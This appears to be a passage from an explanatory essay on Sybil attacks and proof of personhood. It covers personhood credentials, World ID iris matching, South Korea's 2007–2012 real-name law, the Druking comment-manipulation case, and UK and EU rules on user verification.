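Social platforms have a central operator, but that helps only if the operator can tell people apart. Douceur pointed out that networks which identify computers by their IP addresses implicitly rely on whoever assigns the addresses. A platform that asks for a phone number similarly relies on phone companies, which will sell one person several numbers.

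Douceur's proof rules out a guarantee, but graph methods such as SybilRank can still limit the number of undetected fakes when fakes have few friends who are real users. Having an authority does not solve the problem by itself either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no method for making sure that each party gets only one identity. Under his argument, though, the authority does not need to know people's names, as long as it can recognise someone who has already enrolled.

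### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital certificate that an issuer, such as a government, company or nonprofit, gives each person at most once. The holder can show a website that they are a person who has not yet registered there, without the site learning who they are or the issuer learning which sites they use.

The issuer must first check that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It can use documents or biometrics, or rely on a "web of trust" in which existing holders vouch for people they know. A web of trust doesn't reliably prevent duplicates, because someone with two separate circles of friends may collect two credentials. It also needs some trusted members to start from, and Adler and colleagues mention in-person "pseudonym parties" as one source. If all the parties take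 place at the same time, nobody can attend two, which meets Douceur's condition that checks be simultaneous.

As with a passkey, the applicant's phone then creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys. An issuer that checks ID cards can record which card numbers people have used without recording which key went with which card.

To register at a website, the holder must prove that they have the private key for one of the public keys on the list. If they revealed which one, sites could compare records and track them. They therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

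In one simple design, the site receives a number called a challenge, and an answer to it, for every public key on the list. Anyone can produce a valid answer to a challenge they chose themselves, but answering one they couldn't choose requires the private key. The holder of a private key first commits to challenges of their own choosing for everyone else's keys. The site then picks a random total that all the challenges must add up to, which determines the challenge for the holder's own key. The holder uses their private key to answer it, so the site sees a valid answer for every key but can't tell which one required a private key. These proofs grow with the list, so a system with millions of members would need a more compact kind.

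With this proof alone, one person could still open any number of accounts, since the site can't tell one holder from another. The holder therefore also sends a nullifier, a number computed from the private key and the site's identity. A simple version is

nullifier = s^k mod p,

where s is a number that stands for the site, k is the private key, p is a large prime number, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The zero-knowledge proof covers this calculation too, so the holder can't just make up a nullifier.

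Suppose p is 23, Lena's private key is 6 and a forum's number is 5. Her nullifier is the remainder when 5^6, or 15,625, is divided by 23, which is 8. The forum stores the 8 and opens her account. If she tries to open a second one, her key and the forum's number give 8 again, so the forum refuses. If the forum bans her, it can block the 8, and a new email address won't get her back in. On a dating site whose number is 7, her nullifier is 4, so the two sites can't match her accounts by comparing nullifiers. With numbers this small, the sites could find her key by trying every possible key, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

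The limit applies per issuer. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation can shut someone out. If a site accepts credentials from three, one person can open three accounts there, and an operator who wants 1,000 accounts needs the credentials of at least 334 people.

An issuer that protects privacy by keeping no record of who holds which key can't tell which key to cancel when someone loses their phone. A thief could then go on using the old credential after the owner gets a new one. The issuer can keep an encrypted record for such cases, or make all credentials expire quickly.

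### World ID and the arithmetic of iris matching

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the best-known attempt to do this globally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded it. Adler and Hitzig also worked at OpenAI, though their paper does not endorse World ID or any other system. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, describes World's Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises before issuing a World ID. According to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, part of a copy of World's older white paper, the Orb turns the iris images into a code, and a server compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled.

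*Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (Daugman, 2023) explains how such comparisons work. Iris codes from two different eyes disagree on about half their bits. Codes from two images of the same eye also differ slightly because of lighting or eyelids. The system therefore declares a match when the share of differing bits is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.32, about one in 20 million pairs of different eyes would match by chance, and at 0.30 about one in 1.1 billion. Measurements by the US standards institute NIST, including a test with 1.2 trillion comparisons, came close to these predictions.

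A newcomer faces one comparison for each person already enrolled. If p is the false match rate per comparison and N people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly matching at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is roughly p × N while the result is small. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, from the same white paper, gives a cautious early estimate of one in a million for p with a single eye. The table shows what this would mean under two rules, assuming that errors in the two eyes are independent.

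| People enrolled | Newcomers wrongly rejected if either eye matches | Newcomers wrongly rejected only if both eyes match |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 86% | 1 in 1 million |
| 18 million | Practically all | 1 in 56,000 |
| 1 billion | Practically all | 1 in 1,000 |

World's white paper concludes that only the second rule can work for billions of people. Even under that rule, total wrong rejections grow with the square of enrolment, at about p × N² ÷ 2. The total would be around 160 with 18 million people enrolled and 500,000 with a billion.

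Requiring both eyes to match also makes it easier to enrol twice, because the system misses a returning person if it fails to recognise even one eye. At the white paper's estimated failure rate of 0.5% per eye, about 1% of repeat attempts would succeed, regardless of how many people had enrolled.

Daugman, whose algorithms produce the codes he studied, argues that a slightly stricter threshold can offset the extra false matches that come with a larger database. Lowering the threshold by one percentage point cuts false matches about tenfold and adds few missed matches. He calculates that with both eyes and a threshold of 0.29, even one false match among 12 billion people would be unlikely. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* reports that a system in the United Arab Emirates made three billion comparisons a day without a false match. World uses its own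 algorithm, so these figures show what iris matching can achieve but don't measure the Orb's error rate.

Faces are much less distinctive. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, which Daugman treats as good for face recognition, a group of 38 people is more likely than not to contain a false match. At one in a million, a group of 1,177 is enough. A platform that searched millions of selfie videos for repeated faces would therefore wrongly match many pairs of strangers.

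Irises also vary more in some ethnic groups than in others. Daugman's estimates of iris randomness range from about 225 to 265 bits across groups. His figures imply that, at a threshold of 0.28, false matches would be almost 60 times as common at the bottom of this range as at the top. A global system would have to set its threshold for the groups with the least varied irises, or it would wrongly reject their members more often.

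### Enrolment, customers and regulators

World had enrolled 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. It had enrolled about 17.9 million by April 2026, including roughly 1.1 million in North America, according to Axios's *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The project originally aimed to enroll a billion people by 2023.

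Larger reported numbers include people who have never visited an Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* compared 26.1 million World IDs with 12.35 million verified people. In October 2026 World opened its app to users in more than 150 countries, but its "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

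Even if every verified person used X, they would make up only about 3% of its 550 million monthly users. A large platform could therefore offer World ID but could hardly require it. Tinder is extending a Japanese pilot to the United States. Most of the other announced partners, including Zoom, Docusign, Shopify and the login company Okta, are business services.

The Zoom version became generally available to business customers on 18 October 2026. Torpey says it compares the Orb's photograph, which the user keeps on their phone, with a live selfie and the video feed. If all three match, a badge appears on the person's video and stays for 24 hours, or up to 30 days if the employer prefers. Two of the first firms to try it, or their crypto arms, had bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

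Regulators have mostly objected to how World collects data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there because World had induced people to consent with cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order on similar grounds in October 2025. None of the reasons given in these three cases concerned whether the scans could tell people apart. *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* (Biometric Update, April 2026) also lists bans or enforcement in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Portugal and South Korea.

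### Credentials that people lend, sell or automate

As with a passkey, a valid proof doesn't show who is using the key, so people can lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect that if sites don't limit how often each credential can be used, there will be "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to software.

Supporters reply that limits make fraud expensive even if they can't prevent it. If each person could verify only one account, the operator of the fox8 botnet would have needed credentials from 1,140 people to verify all 1,140 accounts. The supply of credentials is limited, and someone who sells their only one loses access to whatever they needed it for.

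That deterrent works only on people who need the credential. The Kenyan and Philippine findings suggest that many people enrolled for the money, and someone who has no other use for a World ID gives up little by selling it. The privacy protections also let a buyer who is banned from one site keep using the credential on every other site, because the sites can't tell that it is the same one.

Issuers can make credentials expire, or they can check periodically that the original holder still has them. World's face comparison for Zoom is a check of this kind. It would stop a buyer who looks nothing like the seller, unless the seller agrees to take a selfie whenever the buyer needs one.

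Adler and colleagues accept that someone might hand a verified dating profile to an AI system to run a scam, but argue that one profile does less damage than hundreds. They also see a legitimate use for credentials in showing that a real person stands behind an AI assistant. World is working with Okta and the software company Vercel on tools to show that a person approved an AI system's actions.

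A personhood credential can limit Sybil accounts, but it doesn't show whether an account is a bot. A site that bans automation would still have to look for signs of it, such as activity at all hours.

### Exclusion and control

Critics also worry about who controls the system. In *The Orb's Eye*, the Institute for National Strategic Studies warns that an authoritarian government, or anyone else who controls the Orbs, could use them to track and profile people across borders. If iris data leaks, people can't change their irises as they would a password.

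World responds that people keep their own images. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that the system encrypts people's identities so that the company can't read them, and quotes World's product chief, Tiago Sada: "Everything is open source and auditable." But to recognise someone who tries to enrol twice, the system must keep something from the first scan. Cryptographers can split each iris code into random-looking pieces that different organisations hold and compare without reassembling them. This protects people as long as the organisations don't pool their pieces.

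Publishing the code also can't prove that a particular Orb is running it without a hidden back door. An issuer could secretly add keys for people who don't exist. The zero-knowledge proofs would hide these among the real ones, so outsiders would need to audit enrolment itself. Adler and colleagues acknowledge the danger of fraudulent credentials and recommend independent audits and a choice of issuers.

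They also suggest making credentials optional, so that people without one can still use a site's basic services. By their own reasoning, this may not be enough. They expect people to become suspicious of AI agents without a credential, because trustworthy owners would have every reason to get one. People without a credential could face the same suspicion. Someone who avoids iris scans for religious reasons, or whose eye disorder makes the scans unreliable, might still be free to post but find that nobody believes they are human.

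### Government identity wallets

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds official documents and can share a single fact from them, such as that the owner is over 18. In a common design, the government signs a list of scrambled entries, one for each fact, and the owner unscrambles only the entry a site needs. The site can check the signature without seeing the owner's name or date of birth. McConvey (2026), in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*, reports that World's new software also supports age checks, using zero-knowledge proofs.

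Proving a single fact, such as being over 18, doesn't limit the number of accounts, since one person can prove it for a hundred accounts. If the wallet showed the same signature each time, a site could spot the repeated use, but different sites could then use the signature to track the owner. To let a site count a person's accounts without this tracking risk, the wallet needs to give each person only one pseudonym per site, and a different one for each site.

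| Check | Does the site learn the person's name? | Can it limit accounts per person? | Can sites link accounts through the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | No | No | No |
| Wallet that discloses only "over 18" | No | Not by itself | Depends on the design |
| Personhood credential | No | Yes, per issuer | No |
| Full identity check | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on top of driving licences and passports, and say British Columbia already issues something similar. Estonia's digital ID card, by contrast, does not hide which cardholder is acting. The design details matter most when the issuer is a government, because it may be able to force websites to hand over their records. If it also had copies of people's private keys, it could compute their nullifiers for any site and find their accounts, so the keys must never leave people's phones.

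About 850 million people have no official ID, so a site that accepted only government credentials would exclude them. Nearly everyone has an iris, which is a strong argument for biometric enrolment, but people without ID would still need an Orb within reach.

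## South Korea's real-name law: checking identity for everyone

Adler and colleagues want personhood credentials to be optional and anonymous. From July 2007 to August 2012, South Korea, by contrast, required people to prove who they were before they could post on the country's largest websites.

The law aimed to reduce abuse and defamation, not bots. According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, an earlier rule from 2004 covered only election-related sites, because politicians worried about how unregulated comments might affect results. The broader law followed several cases around 2005 in which internet users exposed and hounded private individuals. Cho and Kim describe one in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*: a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, a witness posted photos of her, and within days strangers had found out her identity and past.

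### How sites checked identity

At first the law applied to portals and video or blog hosts with at least 300,000 daily users, and to news sites with at least 200,000. It covered 35 sites in 2007. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153, according to the Constitutional Court of Korea (2012), whose ruling ended the law. A site that ignored an order to comply risked a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $30,000.

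Sites could check people by digital certificate, by fax or in person, but seldom did. Most relied on credit-rating agencies, which compared details such as the user's name and resident registration number (the national ID number) with their own records. A match shows that the user knows a real person's name and number, but not that the user is that person.

Readers usually saw only a nickname, but the site had to keep the identity data until six months after a post came down. If nobody deleted the post, the site had to keep the data indefinitely.

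The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, required identity checks only for people who posted. It also exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks. Google refused to apply the checks on YouTube in 2009 and switched off uploads and comments for users in South Korea. Users could restore both by changing their country setting, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012).

### Abuse and participation after 2007

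The regulator's own study found little improvement. Malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and 13.0% a year later.

Woo, Nah and Choi studied the law's effect on message boards in *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (2010) by comparing posts on a community portal before and after it took effect. The numbers of posts, replies and IP addresses fell, and users deleted more of what they had written. Abuse became less common in replies but not in the posts that started a discussion. The improvement came from replies to abusive posts, so the law may have done more to calm quarrels than to prevent them. Cho and Kim point out that the study covered only the ten days on either side of the date the law took effect.

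Cho and Kim used a much larger collection, including two million posts from the political board of a major portal, where users posted under nicknames. They counted posts that contained any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and did the same for the previous summer. Their second site was a newspaper forum that already displayed real names.

| Posts with swear words | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
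|---|---|---|
| Portal, 2007 (law takes effect) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper forum, 2007 (law takes effect) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper forum, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the portal, swearing fell by 1.45 percentage points in 2007, after rising by 0.73 points in the same season of 2006. The difference between these changes, about 2.2 points, is the law's apparent effect. But on the newspaper forum, swearing fell by 1.7 points in 2006, when there was no new law. Ordinary changes in what people argue about could therefore explain much of the change on the portal.

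Individual users do not seem to have become more polite either. Of 199 portal users who had sworn in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after it, compared with 30% in 2006. The overall share of posts with swear words fell from 5.58% to 3.26% over six months, probably because the mix of posts changed. The total number of posts more than doubled as a presidential election approached, so the monthly number with swear words rose from 1,025 to 1,351.

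Participation dipped only briefly. In the first three weeks, posts on the portal fell from 462 to 388 a day, while the number of people posting hardly changed. These results may understate the effect of an identity check on a truly anonymous forum, because most large Korean sites already asked for registration numbers at sign-up, so existing users had to do nothing new in July 2007.

A later study, Cho and Kwon's *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (2015), found more abuse where the checks applied. It compared 13,219 political comments on 26 sites during the parliamentary election campaign of April 2012, when the law was nearing its end and some news sites had already dropped the checks. On the five sites that still verified users, 18.1% of comments contained insults or swearing, against 11.5% on the other 21. Heavy commenters wrote a larger share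 of the comments on the verifying sites, but with the same mix of light, moderate and heavy commenters as elsewhere, those sites would still have had a rate of about 17%.

Cho and Kwon treat the sites' decisions to keep or drop the checks as random. That assumption is weak because one group has only five sites, and a site with a rowdy audience may have had more reason to keep checking. The study is better evidence that the checks had no large benefit than that they did harm. Among comments from people who had logged in through a social media account, which showed their profile to other readers, 10.7% were abusive, compared with 17.0% of the rest. People who chose that option may have been politer to begin with, but they may also have cared more about what acquaintances might see than about a record on the site's server.

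### A data breach and a unanimous ruling

In summer 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of 49 million people. Index on Censorship's *South Korea* lists names, mobile phone numbers and email addresses among the stolen data, and reports that the government then planned to scrap the real-name system. The law was part of the reason companies held so much data, because it stopped them from deleting the identity records of anyone whose posts were still online, but many companies had already been collecting such data before 2007.

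The Constitutional Court struck the law down on 23 August 2012, before the government had repealed it. Media Today, an online news publisher, had brought the case with three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites. All the judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable way to pursue it. But they found the law unconstitutional because it restricted far more speech than necessary and achieved too little in return.

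The court reasoned that police could already trace many offenders through IP addresses and that victims could have posts removed or sue for damages. The regulator had objected that readers never saw the real names, but the judges replied that people unsure of what was illegal would often stay silent rather than give their name and registration number. The judges also said the law treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers" and shut out foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no registration number.

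Users could avoid the checks by moving to foreign sites or to the exempt social networks, and the regulator's own research showed no significant drop in defamatory or insulting posts. The court conceded that tracing an IP address fails when someone uses another person's computer or account, but added that an identity check also fails when someone uses another person's name and registration number.

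The court preferred IP addresses, which also expose people. But police look up an address after a suspected offence, whereas the law collected everyone's identity in advance.

Some identity checks remained after the ruling. Most websites could no longer collect registration numbers, but mobile phone companies still required them, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013). A phone number could therefore still be linked to a named person. In 2021 the Constitutional Court also struck down the separate checks for election-period posts on news sites, according to Election Judgments' *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). It later voted five to four to uphold checks on message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

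### The Druking affair

*Inside ‘Druking’ scandal* (2018) describes how the news pages of Naver, South Korea's largest portal, placed the comments with the most "agree" clicks at the top. A blogger known as Druking and his followers used a program called King Crab to click "agree" or "disagree" automatically from many accounts. They began in late 2016, four years after the real-name law ended, and supported Moon Jae-in, who won the May 2017 presidential election.

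The affair came to light in early 2018, after the group had turned against the government. Druking had wanted a consul general's post for an associate but didn't get it. Asia Economy reported that Naver asked the police to investigate after comments attacking the decision to form a joint ice hockey team with North Korea suddenly gained huge numbers of clicks and the leader of the ruling party accused Naver of neglecting fake news.

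Korea JoongAng Daily's *More manipulation by ‘Druking’* reports that the first indictment concerned 614 user IDs and two comments. Police then found that the group had used 2,290 IDs to make about 2.1 million clicks on 20,000 comments under 675 articles on 17 and 18 January 2018 alone, according to Kang's *South Korean police uncover online comment manipulation*.

The best figures for the whole operation come from the trials. Lee (2019), in *Governor Kim Kyoung-soo sentenced to 2 years for online opinion-rigging*, reports over 99.7 million clicks and 80,000 articles. The charges against the governor, an ally of President Moon, cite a lower total of about 88.4 million clicks on 1.19 million comments on the portals Naver and Daum (Bae, in *'Druking Comment Manipulation' Kim Kyung-soo... Supreme Court Verdict on the 21st*). The Supreme Court of Korea (2021) upheld the governor's conviction for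 conspiring in the manipulation. Druking received three years in prison.

At least some of the accounts were linked to real people. The court fined seven members of Druking's group for helping him and found that they had supplied SIM cards registered in their own and relatives' names, according to Asia Economy's *7 Key Members of Gyeonggomo Involved in 'Druking Manipulation' Fined*. The group used the cards to switch between accounts. Some members also clicked by hand, so the operation was only partly automated. The published counts don't show how many of the 2,290 IDs belonged to members, relatives or strangers.

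If Naver had checked the owner of such a phone number, it would have found a real person with a genuine ID. The check would not have shown that a program was clicking or that Druking was directing it. Ordinary readers could also have written the comments, since the program only had to change their ranking. The old law applied only to people who posted, so a click on "agree" might not have required an identity check even when the law was in force.

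The IDs' activity revealed far more. In those two days in January, they averaged 917 clicks each, or about one every three minutes, day and night. The trial court relied on testimony, phone messages and computer log files to convict the governor.

Naver still finds automation through abnormal traffic. In October 2026, it noticed such traffic while looking into an unrelated counting error and asked police to investigate automated abuse in reviews of the film *The Assassin(s)*, according to 안 (2026) in *네이버, ‘암살자(들)’ 관람평 어뷰징에 경찰 수사 의뢰…영화 평점 노출도 손본다*.

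Identity records could help more with other questions, such as whether an account's operator is foreign. *KAIST study flags 24,000 online accounts suspected of foreign-linked influence* (Nam, 2026) reports that researchers at the Korean university KAIST examined 112.66 million Naver comments and flagged about 24,000 accounts as suspected parts of foreign influence operations. The wording of a comment can't establish where its author lives. A verified Korean identity would be some evidence that the operator isn't foreign, but only weak evidence if such identities are for sale.

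### The price of an account and the cost to everyone else

Renting a Naver ID in 2018 cost about 900 won a day or 30,000 won a month, according to HanCinema's *Korean Portals Drag Heels Over Online Opinion-Rigging*. At the daily rate, someone without Druking's followers could have rented 2,290 IDs for two days for about 4.1 million won ($3,800), a sum that would hardly deter anyone trying to influence a national election.

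As with personhood credentials, a limit of one account per person would raise the price of accounts, especially if the law punished people for lending theirs. A limit on clicks would multiply the effect, because an operator would need more accounts. If each account could click only 50 times a day, 2.1 million clicks in two days would take 21,000 accounts. Identity checks would stop the operator from getting around the click limit by opening more accounts himself. He would have to find 21,000 people willing to lend their names, and any of them might reveal the scheme.

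Verification also makes it easier to hold people accountable. The members who supplied SIM cards had registered them in their own or family members' names, which made it hard to deny involvement. Victims of defamation also want to be able to find the person responsible. But a verified name identifies only the person who registered the account, so investigators may still have to find whoever operated it.

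Identity checks burden everyone who posts, including people with good reasons to hide their names. The Constitutional Court argued that anonymity lets people without power criticise the majority and the state. In a separate criminal case, an appeal court found that the head of a military intelligence command had ordered agents to identify accounts that criticised the president and the government. The Supreme Court of Korea (2021) sent that part of the case back for a new hearing. Agents with a similar order could identify people much more easily if every website kept a list of its users' names.

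### Optional checks in Britain and paid badges in Europe

Section 64 of the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest services, known as Category 1, to offer all adult users in the country the option of verifying their identity. The services can use any verification method, including one that doesn't involve documents. The Act also requires them to let adults filter out unverified users. Critics of the Korean law would have less to object to here, since nobody has to identify themselves to post, but users who don't verify may lose part of their audience.

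The duty applies only to services that the regulator, Ofcom, has placed on a public register. Ofcom had planned to publish the register in the summer of 2025 but postponed it after a legal challenge from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The duty therefore did not yet apply to any company at the start of 2026, when Ofcom was aiming to publish the register that July.

European Union law restricts what platforms can claim about verification, though it does not require them to verify users. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because of its blue checkmark. The Commission found that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. It considered this deceptive because the practice exposed users to impersonation and scams and made it harder for them to judge whether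 an account was authentic. The rest of the fine concerned X's advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data.
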